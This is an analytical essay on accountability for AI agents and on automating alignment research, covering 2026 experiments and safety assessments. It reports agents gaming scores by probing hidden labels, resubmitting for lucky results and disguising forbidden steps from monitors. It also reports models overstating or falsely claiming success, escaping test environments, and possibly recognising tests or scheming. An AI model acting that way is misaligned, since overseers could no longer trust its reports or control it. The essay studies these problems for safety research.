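In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the actions of machines that learn from experience. We normally hold people responsible for a machine's actions only if they could foresee and control what it did. When a machine learns from experience, neither its makers nor its users can fully predict what it will do.

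This argument is more convincing for a single error than for a policy. Nobody at the accountant's company could have predicted that the agent would be wrong about this particular login. But if the managers knew that it wrongly closed one alert in 10,000, and had it close 100,000 alerts a year, they could predict about ten such mistakes a year. They chose to accept those mistakes, and they can answer for that choice. The gap is more serious when an agent does something that testing gave no sign it might do, such as inventing identities to pressure someone. Even then, the law can make the company pay compensation without finding anyone at fault, as it often does with defective products, but that leaves open who is to blame.

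In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish is concerned about blame falling on the wrong person. She compares some human operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. These operators take the blame because they are nearest, despite having had little control, and this protects the technology and the organization behind it.

Trying to solve Matthias's problem can easily cause Elish's. If a company worries that nobody is responsible for an agent's decisions, the simplest fix is to have an analyst approve them. Her name is then on every closure, including the accountant's, even though other people chose the agent, wrote its instructions and decided how many closures she had to review.

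### Time, training and authority

Whether it is fair to blame the analyst depends on what she could have done. Passi and Singh argue that an overseer needs to know what the system can and can't do, see enough of its work, control it, and step in before the damage is done. They think companies mostly provide ways to step in, such as a pause button, and neglect the knowledge and visibility a person needs to decide when to press it.

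They cite a study in which five cooperating agents worked out which two US presidents' birth cities are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. If the triage agents left a log that long for each of the day's 100 closed alerts, the analyst would need 50 hours to read them all. In an eight-hour day, she has less than five minutes for each alert.

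Training matters because a result can look right even if the agent used a bad method. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that asked agents to measure how fruit flies moved when a light was on. One agent used a single fly to represent the whole group, and by chance that fly's speed was close enough to the group's average for the answer to pass an automatic check. The scientists discovered the mistake only when they reviewed the procedure. An agent checking the accountant's login could make a similar mistake. If it always relies on the calendar, it will usually be right, so the analyst needs to know that calendars can be out of date and be able to check whether the agent looked at anything else.

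Authority means that an overseer can act on what she finds. Passi and Singh recommend that organizations specify who can stop an agent, revoke its access, order it to repeat its work or contest its output. They also want oversight to count as part of the job, with time set aside for it. An analyst who can reopen one alert but can't suspend an agent that keeps making the same mistake lacks the authority to address the cause.

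These recommendations are sensible, but they come from interviews and fieldwork, and Passi and Singh didn't measure whether following them reduces errors. They also argue that human oversight will always be necessary because agents will always fail sometimes. That shows agents need oversight, but not that people must do all of it.

To decide how much blame is fair, a company could plant test errors and record how many analysts catch them. If most analysts with the same workload catch the outdated calendar, missing it was probably a personal lapse. If nearly all of them miss it, disciplining one analyst would leave the next one just as likely to miss it.

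### Does every decision need a human reviewer?

People who want a human reviewer for every decision can argue that accountability is too remote without one. If the company as a whole is responsible, each manager can blame another department, and the company can treat payouts as a cost of doing business. A named reviewer has a duty toward each case she reviews. She can stop the harm before it happens, and investigators can question her afterwards.

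The opposing view is that an organization can be accountable without anyone looking at each case, as long as it compensates the victims and explains what went wrong. Bank customers don't usually care whether a person or a program made an error in their account, provided the bank corrects it. This view also puts the pressure on the people who can change the system.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, which fits the evidence that reviewers miss many errors. He also argued that the promise of human oversight makes faulty algorithms seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that the planned oversight works,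 and to submit both to democratic review. Private companies have no voters to review their plans, so applying his proposal to them would require a regulator or an outside auditor to do the review.

In the accountant's case, the reviewer adds little accountability. She had a duty to check the closure and could have reopened the alert. But she can't explain why the agent relied on the calendar or why she had 100 closures to review, and she can't compensate 40,000 customers. The company can dismiss her, but that wouldn't stop the agent from relying on calendars. Her approval might even make the company's explanation less accurate, if it reports the theft as one employee's mistake.

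Relying on the organization also has a weakness, because an organization answers only for failures that come to light. If an alert is mistakenly closed, the intrusion stays hidden until somebody looks again or the stolen data turn up. Li and colleagues mention a similar problem with a Deloitte report published by the Australian government. The report contained an invented quotation from a court judgment, which became known only after a university researcher alerted the media.

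Undetected failures also weaken the company's incentive to be careful. In the earlier example, a missed intrusion cost the company $100,000 and its customers $400,000. Suppose the company compensates customers fully whenever a missed intrusion comes to light, but only one in five does. It then expects to pay them an average of $80,000 per missed intrusion. If it counts only its own costs, it will act as though a miss costs $180,000 instead of $500,000. An alert that costs $50 to read will then seem worth reading only if the chance that it is a real intrusion is at least about 0.03%, up from 0.01%. To correct this through payments alone, a court would have to charge the company $2 million for every missed intrusion that came to light (400,000 / 0.2).

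A more practical answer is to find more of the failures. The company could have people or an independent system reinvestigate a random sample of closed alerts, and a regulator could require the company to report the results. Each agent would also need a named owner, senior enough to change its instructions, hire more analysts or switch it off. This person would answer for the error rate and the sampling, not for having read each alert. This arrangement covers all four parts of accountability, because the agent and its owner share the duty and the power, the owner explains, and the company pays.

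Requiring a company to pay for harm is a poor safeguard when the harm is larger than the company can afford. In the earlier example of an AI laboratory, the developer could lose only a twentieth of what a disaster cost, so most of the victims' losses would go uncompensated whatever a court decided. In that case, protection has to come mainly from the duties and powers that apply before a release, including the power of someone outside the company to stop the release.

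The case for a human reviewer is much stronger when a decision targets a particular person. Suppose the agent decides that the accountant stole the records herself, and the company is about to dismiss her. She needs to be able to tell her side first to somebody who can question the evidence and reverse the decision, because a later payment wouldn't fully make up for losing her job and reputation. When an agent closes an alert, nobody has been accused, so the company can more reasonably skip the review.

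## What AI agents already do in alignment research

In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed handing much of the field's work to AI. He wanted to build a system just capable and well-behaved enough to do alignment research, then have it work out how to align its more powerful successors. He expected people to keep up because checking such research should be easier than producing it. OpenAI set up a team around this idea in 2023 and dissolved it the next year, when Leike moved to Anthropic.

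Two experiments at Anthropic in 2026 are among the most direct tests of the plan so far. In both, agents had several days to work on a problem and improve a score.

### How the automated researchers worked

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described agents that tried to train ten known faults out of language models. Each run dealt with one fault and used five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. It went through these steps:

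1. **Literature survey.** Four other agents searched the web and wrote a shared survey of earlier methods, in enough detail for a reader to reproduce each one.
2. **Proposal.** Each agent read the survey and the results so far, ranked a few candidate methods, and wrote a short paper about its first choice. The software froze this paper before any result came in, so the agent couldn't later rewrite its reasoning to fit the outcome.
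3. **Code check.** A monitor, also built on Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Another monitor checked that the code did what the paper described.
4. **Training.** The agent trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. **Scoring.** A separate program tested the trained model and returned its scores. The agent never saw the test questions.
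6. **Sharing.** The result went onto a leaderboard and a forum that all five agents could read, so they could build on each other's code.

Each agent then tried again, using a file of notes on what it had tried, and kept going until the scores stopped rising or 48 hours had passed. If scoring took another half hour, five agents could make about 240 attempts in that time. They made between 44 and 221, depending on the fault.

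### A score that rewards progress on every benchmark

Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. For each one, the program calculated what share of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the training had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

For example, raising a score from 0.5 to 0.9 closes 80% of the gap to 1.0. The program then combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, its ordinary average is 60% but its geometric mean is zero. A method that closes 60% on all three gets 60% by either measure.

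This matters because a model can learn to pass one test and still have the fault. The jailbreak benchmarks, for instance, use three ways of disguising harmful requests, and a model that learned to recognize only one of them would score close to zero.

A model that refused every request would also resist jailbreaks, so the program disqualified methods that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, math skills or ability to follow instructions.

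### What the agents achieved

The agents made progress on all ten faults, though much more on some than on others:

| Fault | What the model does | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, asserts something it otherwise treats as false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
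| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an unnecessary advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
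| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For every fault, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements mostly held up in longer conversations in which another AI model made up new situations to provoke the fault. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, their fixes didn't carry over in this way.

The target models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters, but the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In separate week-long runs, agents reduced all ten faults together in open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters.

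The fixes made instruction-following worse in all ten cases, and the disqualification rule mostly missed this. In five cases the score fell by 9.5 to 12 points, which means the model failed about one more prompt in ten. With only 200 test prompts, the rule reliably caught only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can exclude a collapse in a model's abilities but can't show that they are unchanged.

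They also tried something closer to Leike's plan. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on this data, the model closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The model is probably further behind the released version than these scores indicate, because the agent was working to improve that audit, while Anthropic's training presumably had many other aims.

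### Agents against 28 researchers

For comparison, the study collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. All had written a paper about at least one of the faults, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the ideas covered. The agents closed 67% of the gap on jailbreaks, compared with 10% for the best human idea, and 26% on sycophancy, compared with 12%.

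The comparison favors the agents because the researchers submitted an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing how it performed. The agents needed an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea, and 14.5 hours on jailbreaks, so their advantage probably came more from trial and error than from better first ideas.

The agents' result is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high. An error of that size could explain part of the lead on sycophancy, but very little of the 57-point lead on jailbreaks.

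Researchers given a week to revise their ideas might well catch up, but that would be expensive. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, not counting the graphics processors, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time. For problems like these, agents could be the better choice even if people did equally well.

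Starting from human ideas didn't help either. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups performed about equally well. But both groups still relied on earlier human research. The agents had all read the survey of published research, most of which people had presumably written, and on sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed an approach from a 2023 paper. In a single test without the survey, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%.

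### The earlier experiment and its loopholes

The other Anthropic experiment is described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike. It studied a problem that people may face when they train models that know more than they do. The labels people provide will contain mistakes, and the model has to learn to do better than the people who labeled its data. To simulate this, the researchers had a small model label examples, then asked agents to find the best way to train a larger model on those labels. A score of 0 means the larger model does no better than the small one, and a score of 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels.

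Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Unlike the 28 researchers, these two could learn from their results, but they were adjusting known methods, while the agents could invent new ones.

The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding data. The researchers tried another of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, but it gained only half a point, which could be chance. They suspect they didn't set it up well.

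Human direction did help in this experiment. Agents did much better when each started from a different, loosely described research direction than when all nine chose their own, because without directions they soon converged on a few similar ideas. The two studies may not conflict. The August agents received a single detailed idea, and Wen and colleagues had found in early trials that detailed ideas prepared in advance worked worse than loose directions. The later agents also ran on a newer model and had the shared survey.

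The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct, so they could ignore the small model's labels. In the coding task, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also changed one answer at a time in their submissions and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct labels. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found others.

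The August study closed several of these loopholes. Its agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, and the operating system blocked their access to the hidden benchmark. The researchers still identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a higher score by chance, which one agent described in its reasoning as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In other attempts, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the monitor. Resubmitting was the only form of cheating that worked, and only one resubmission reached the top three on a leaderboard.

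The true rate of cheating may be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision on each suspected case and may share blind spots with the agents, which ran on the same model. Planting known examples of cheating among the records would show how many of them the model misses.

### What people still supplied

People decided which ten faults to work on, which models to use and what counted as cheating. They also wrote the agents' instructions, which named the benchmarks and included a one-line hint for improving each score.

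Most importantly, the researchers chose and checked the benchmarks. For each candidate, they read about 25 test items and 25 model responses to make sure that the labels were right and that the test provoked the intended fault rather than just confusing the model. With four to six safety benchmarks per fault, this came to 2,000 to 3,000 items and responses, or about a week's work at a minute each. That week of checking supported up to 2,400 hours of work by the agents.

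The check was fairly light. If 5% of a benchmark's labels were wrong, a random sample of 25 labels would contain no mistakes 28% of the time (0.95^25 ≈ 0.28). Agents could check many more labels and might make fewer mistakes, so humans needn't do this part of the work for long. Deciding which faults matter is a form of scoping, and better agents wouldn't resolve the question of who should make that decision.

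Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve their scores on without exploiting them. The two experiments support this, since the agents had few limits other than the quality of the score.

### Who decided in one development project

*Atria Dawn* (2026) reports on a large language model built for research and engineering. It uses 769 task records from 56 participants to describe how people and agents divided the work in a real project, whereas experiments show what agents can do on their own. Most of the work was general AI development, so alignment teams may divide theirs differently.

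AI took part in 96.5% of the tasks for which participants gave a clear answer. Most often, AI proposed a method or its settings and a person selected from the proposals, which happened in 55.4% of such decisions. People made the final choice in 85.5% of decisions about methods and 93.4% of decisions about goals or scope.

These figures show who made the final choice, but not whether a human needed to make it. The project never let agents make the final choice on a comparable set of tasks, so nobody knows whether the results would have been worse. A researcher who accepted every proposal without reading it would still count as having made the choice, and the published figures don't show how often people rejected a proposal. A better test would let agents choose the method in a random half of cases and compare the results.

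How stuck tasks got moving again is somewhat better evidence that people were needed. Of the 588 tasks with a recorded difficulty, 76% moved forward because a person stepped in, while agents recovered by themselves in 23%. People rarely took over the work. In about 35% of cases they supplied context or clarified what they wanted, and in another 35% they diagnosed the problem or changed the method. Some of that context, such as the missing facts about tunnels on the university network, could probably have gone into the agents' instructions. Participants were also recalling these events afterwards, and a person who steps in quickly never learns whether the agent would have recovered.

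The median number of agent actions per human prompt also rose, from 11 to 28.5 in four weeks among 22 participants. The developers warn that people could end up as reviewers who can only say "yes". Many of them had already switched off their agents' permission prompts so that long runs wouldn't stall, which the report attributes to convenience rather than a deliberate decision about authority.

### How much research does AI lead?

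In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it isn't independent evidence of how well they do research.

Anthropic's figure also depends heavily on what "led" means. In the Atria Dawn project, for example, AI took part in 96.5% of tasks, people selected an AI proposal in 55.4% of decisions about methods, and AI made the final choice in 9.2% of those decisions. The rise at Anthropic is probably more informative than the level, if the company rated both months in the same way.

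A shared list of tasks would make such estimates easier to compare. The research group Epoch AI has divided the work of an AI company into more than sixty research and development tasks and rated how far current systems automate each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. These ratings are also judgments, but outsiders can dispute them one task at a time.

### Research without a score to improve

Agents have done much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would answer a question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of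 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to the original authors' ideas. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours. They submitted their drafts to other AI systems for review dozens of times and never got an acceptance. The reviews raised many of the problems the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

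The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary of the study, two of the researchers also acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI. Two papers are a very small sample, although a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

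A larger test had similar results. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists for 15 ways to follow up their own papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, and for the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. Missing one condition was enough to fail, but 114 papers also failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that didn't match its own records. GPT-6 Astra did best on integrity, with 11 of its 15 papers passing, but it also graded the papers.

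Agents have also struggled to invent a training method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to match the gains from a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper that introduced it. With thousands of dollars of computing time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups.

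### What separates the successes from the failures

| Study | Task | How agents could tell whether an attempt had worked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Reduce ten known faults | A separate program scored it | 26–96% of the gap closed |
| Wen and colleagues | Train a model on flawed labels | A separate program scored it | 97% of the gap closed |
| Owen and Bye | Invent a training method | They ran their own experiments | At most 15% of the human method's gain |
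| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer two open questions | They judged it themselves, with AI reviews | Both papers rejected |
| Lee and colleagues | Write 15 follow-up papers | They compared it with a list of conditions | None of 135 papers met every condition |

Much of the difference seems to come from whether a separate program scores each attempt. The agents in the August experiment and the two rejected papers all ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the model can't explain the different results. The agents kept finding better methods when they got a score after every attempt, but they were bad at recognizing failed approaches on their own. The supporting software also differed between the studies, so the comparison isn't perfect.

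The conditions in Lee and colleagues' test didn't fill this gap, even though the agents knew all of them in advance. The agents still had to judge whether their own work met each condition, and they were too lenient.

Agents struggle with tasks that require a new idea, even when the result can be measured. Owen and Bye could measure how much a method improved a model, but their agents still found little. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents look for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. The best models did far better than the rest, but their winning methods all resembled published ones. Known ideas were also enough for most of the ten faults in the August study, as the sycophancy methods show.

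Agents also depend on each attempt being quick. Chen and colleagues point out that some faults may appear only after a model has been working for days. If each attempt took two days, their five agents would have made five attempts in 48 hours instead of about 150.

These are limits of ability and may not last. In Lee and colleagues' test, six of the nine agents failed the integrity check on every paper, while the newest OpenAI model passed on most of its papers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, so failures from the summer may not reliably indicate what agents can do by winter.

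People can also make a problem workable for agents by building a good benchmark for it. Agents may eventually help build benchmarks too. Chen and colleagues suggest developing software that turns a few examples of a newly discovered fault into a full evaluation. But if the same agent wrote the benchmark and trained models to pass it, it could make the test too easy without anyone noticing, so a person or an independent system would have to check the benchmark. Checking is hardest for problems on which people's own judgment is unreliable, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that an automated researcher's mistakes on such problems could go undetected.

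## Judging whether an AI system is safe

People may be unreliable judges of whether a new AI model is safe. If so, leaving the judgment to them is risky, but so is handing it to AI agents, because people can't tell whether the agents judge well.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in a plan much like Leike's. People and many copies of a current agent, Agent N, work out how to align its more capable successor, Agent N+1. They then produce an overall safety assessment, which here means an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. An agent is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden goal. If the estimate is high enough, the company puts Agent N+1 to work, and it then helps assess Agent N+2.

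The plan could fail because Agent N is scheming and sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to align Agent N+1. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside. They argue that even if no agent is deceiving anyone, the research could contain unnoticed mistakes, and the company would then deploy a dangerous model that it believed was safe.

### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and indirect measures

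The argument starts from a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, although people may still be good at it. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to write down a rule for doing so.

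Human judgment is also systematically flawed in hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. Asking more people doesn't solve this, because they tend to make the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of 19th-century physicists, who believed that a substance called the aether carried light waves. Physicists gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

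Suppose a laboratory asks a model 1,000 questions designed to elicit lies, and it lies on three. Counting the lies is a crisp task, but deciding what the count implies about a model that will run the laboratory's servers is a fuzzy one, and nobody can look up the right answer. Bowkis and colleagues call this count an alignment proxy, an indirect measure of how the model would behave when it matters. Other proxies come from experiments on models with deliberately implanted flaws and from probes that read a model's internal activity.

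Experts already disagree about how useful such measures are. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed with the company mainly about how well the alignment assessment could detect misalignment, since a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it.

Some tasks that look crisp also require fuzzy judgments. An agent that searches for dangerous behavior in another model has to choose which behaviors to look for, build situations that might provoke them, and interpret what the model does. A person who reads only the number of failures found will learn little about those choices.

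### Results that are unsafe to check

Physicists were able to abandon the mistaken theory of the aether because they could keep testing their ideas without much danger. Griffin (2026) argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that alignment researchers may not be able to do this. He describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish harms nobody but the results may not carry over to patients.

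Research on making AI more capable gets fairly direct and fairly safe feedback. If an agent proposes a new training method, the company can try it and see whether the model's scores improve. Even the effects of a vague task, such as writing a document about company culture, might eventually show up in profits. But nobody can check a method for aligning a superintelligent system by building the system, waiting to see whether it causes a catastrophe, and then correcting the method. Griffin warns that if this difference in feedback persists as models improve, automated alignment research could fall behind capabilities research, even if the alignment problem is solvable in principle.

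Laboratories get some direct feedback while their models' failures are still survivable. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The next month, Anthropic cited recent security incidents when it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Real failures can therefore correct an assessment, but they are much better evidence about current models than about more capable ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or take obviously deceptive actions, which makes their failures easier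 to find.

### Why AI-made research might hide mistakes better

Human research has undetected mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect the mistakes in AI-made research to be harder to find.

The main reason reviewers may miss a larger share of an agent's mistakes is that developers train agents on human approval. Suppose an agent's papers contain 100 mistakes, of which reviewers would catch 80. Training that penalizes the mistakes reviewers catch might remove 70 of those 80. The papers would then contain fewer mistakes, but reviewers would catch only 10 of the remaining 30. A company that still thinks its reviewers catch 80% of mistakes will trust a clean review too much.

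In this example, the training has still made the papers better. AI-made research would be worse than before only if training also taught the agent new mistakes that look right, or if the agent wrote so much that the mistakes added up. With ten times as many papers, reviewers would miss 200 mistakes instead of 20 even if they read each paper as carefully as before, which they probably wouldn't have time to do.

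Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Models can also pick up clues about a text's author that are too subtle for a reviewer to notice. Eventually, the arguments for a model's safety might rest on concepts that people can't follow, however long they spend reviewing them.

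A mistake in a measure of success does more harm than a mistake in a single paper. In the experiments with automated researchers, people chose the benchmarks. If agents choose the benchmarks, any flaw in them will affect the work of every later agent that tries to improve its score.

Bowkis and colleagues offer arguments and examples here but do not measure how many mistakes reviewers miss. They cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show that models produce misleading work under pressure, but the testers caught it. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. Human scientists also write to please reviewers, so models differ from them in degree, and nobody yet knows by how much.

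### Five tests with a shared weakness

Even if every piece of research is correct, a laboratory can combine the results wrongly. Suppose it runs five tests on a new model, each of which misses an unsafe model 10% of the time. If the misses are unrelated, the chance that all five tests miss an unsafe model is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. But suppose that one unsafe model in 20 can recognize a test and behaves well until it ends. This defeats all five tests at once, so the chance that they all miss an unsafe model is about 0.05, which is 5,000 times higher.

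Each test still misses 10% of unsafe models: the 5% that recognize tests, and about one in 19 of the others. Someone who measured the tests one at a time would therefore find nothing wrong. More tests of the same kind hardly help:

| Number of tests | Chance that all miss, if misses are unrelated | Chance that all miss, with the shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 19 |
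| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 20 |

The error carries over into the safety assessment. Suppose the laboratory thought beforehand that the model had a one in five chance of being unsafe, and that safe models always pass. After five passes, the chance that the model is unsafe is

(0.2 × chance that all five miss) / (0.2 × chance that all five miss + 0.8)

If the misses are unrelated, this comes to one in 400,000. With the shared weakness, it is about one in 81.

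Adding one test of a different kind would help more than adding any number of similar ones. If the new test missed half of all unsafe models, including half of those that recognize the other tests, it would look like the worst test in the set on its own, but it would cut the chance that every test misses an unsafe model from 5% to 2.5%.

The 5% figure for the shared weakness is hard to establish because it can't be worked out from the five miss rates. Those rates are compatible with a combined miss rate of one in 100,000, but also with one in 10 if the tests always fail together. Somebody has to judge where in that range the true rate lies, which is a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task.

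Bowkis and colleagues trace such connections to three sources. Agents share training data and internal weights (the numbers a model learns in training), human reviewers share biases, and research papers share assumptions and methods. For example, ten papers might depend on the same theory of how language models work. Comparing tests in pairs can also overlook a connection. Suppose tests A and B each miss half of unsafe models independently, and test C misses an unsafe model whenever A and B both miss it or both catch it. Any two of these tests look unrelated, but a quarter of unsafe models get past all three, instead of the eighth that would if all three tests were independent.

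Engineers who write safety cases sometimes draw a network showing which pieces of evidence depend on which, but this only helps with the connections somebody has thought of. A company could also have an agent pick out a few decisive studies, which would be easier to combine, but the company would then have to trust the agent's choice.

### One claim that supports many others

The first main claim in Anthropic's August risk assessment is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He adds that the evidence for the claim comes largely from evaluations, which a model with covert capabilities might be able to distort. Mowshowitz thinks the claim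 is probably true of current models. Even if it is, the later claims that rest on it are not separate evidence of safety.

The assessment also relies on the argument that Anthropic would have noticed serious misbehavior. Mowshowitz objects that the company did not notice models reaching the real internet during security tests until incidents at OpenAI led it to review its records. To do this quickly, Anthropic had an agent search for the affected records, then scanned about 141,000 of them and found three cases of unauthorized access to real systems. The agent had missed a set of records, which staff found in August while gathering files to share with METR. These contained a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. METR had published its review of the sabotage report on that model in March, so neither Anthropic nor METR could have taken the case into account.

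Preparing the files for an outside reviewer exposed the gap before the review began. This benefit of independent review takes little effort to get, and it doesn't depend on the reviewer being better at the job than the company.

### Automating the checkable research first

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He sorts research by how people can check it. In "number-go-up" research, they look at whether a score improved. In "normal science", they ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed or a theory fits the data, but can settle many of them with further experiments or mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they mostly have to rely on thinking and arguing.

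People have a good record of judging normal science but a much weaker one with conceptual research. Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science. This research may even be easier than biology in some ways, because researchers can examine every part of a model and run experiments at computer speed. He therefore proposes automating experimental alignment research first, then using huge amounts of it to find better ways of checking conceptual research.

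For example, researchers could leave recent string theory results out of a model's training data and ask physicists from other fields to rediscover them with the model's help. If the physicists succeed, their method lets people get reliable answers on a subject they can't judge themselves. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether an AI assistant helps readers find them.

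Carlsmith wants agents that do alignment research about as well as the best human experts and could then help with the harder problems. His proposal doesn't require checking the work of a superintelligence. He also expects companies to spend heavily on working out how to check what AI produces, because they need this to automate other kinds of work.

The results so far give his first step mixed support. Agents did well on alignment problems with a score to improve, but poorly when they had to design their own experiments, which is closer to normal science. Human experts could at least see those failures, as he would expect.

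Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than the titles of their papers suggest. He accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people could do most of this themselves for the first expert-level automated researcher. The five-test example gives reason to doubt this, because each test could be excellent normal science and the combined estimate could still be wrong by a factor of 5,000.

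Experiments can shrink that gap when researchers suspect a specific weakness. For example, if they suspect that models recognize tests, they can make the tests more realistic and see whether behavior gets worse. This turns part of a fuzzy judgment into a measurement. Experiments help much less with weaknesses nobody has thought of, which may cause the worst errors in a safety assessment.

### Training agents to judge better

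People's approval is a poor guide on these tasks, so Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers can't simply train agents on it. They discuss two alternatives.

One approach is generalization, in which developers train an agent on tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't. Suppose developers want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests and score its predictions exactly. An agent that gets very good at this may have learned a lot about why models lie. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, it may have learned only how models behave in those tests. The developers can't find out which by grading the agent's experiments, because they have no reliable way to grade them. They would need a theory that predicts when skills carry over,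 or a better way to judge the experiments.

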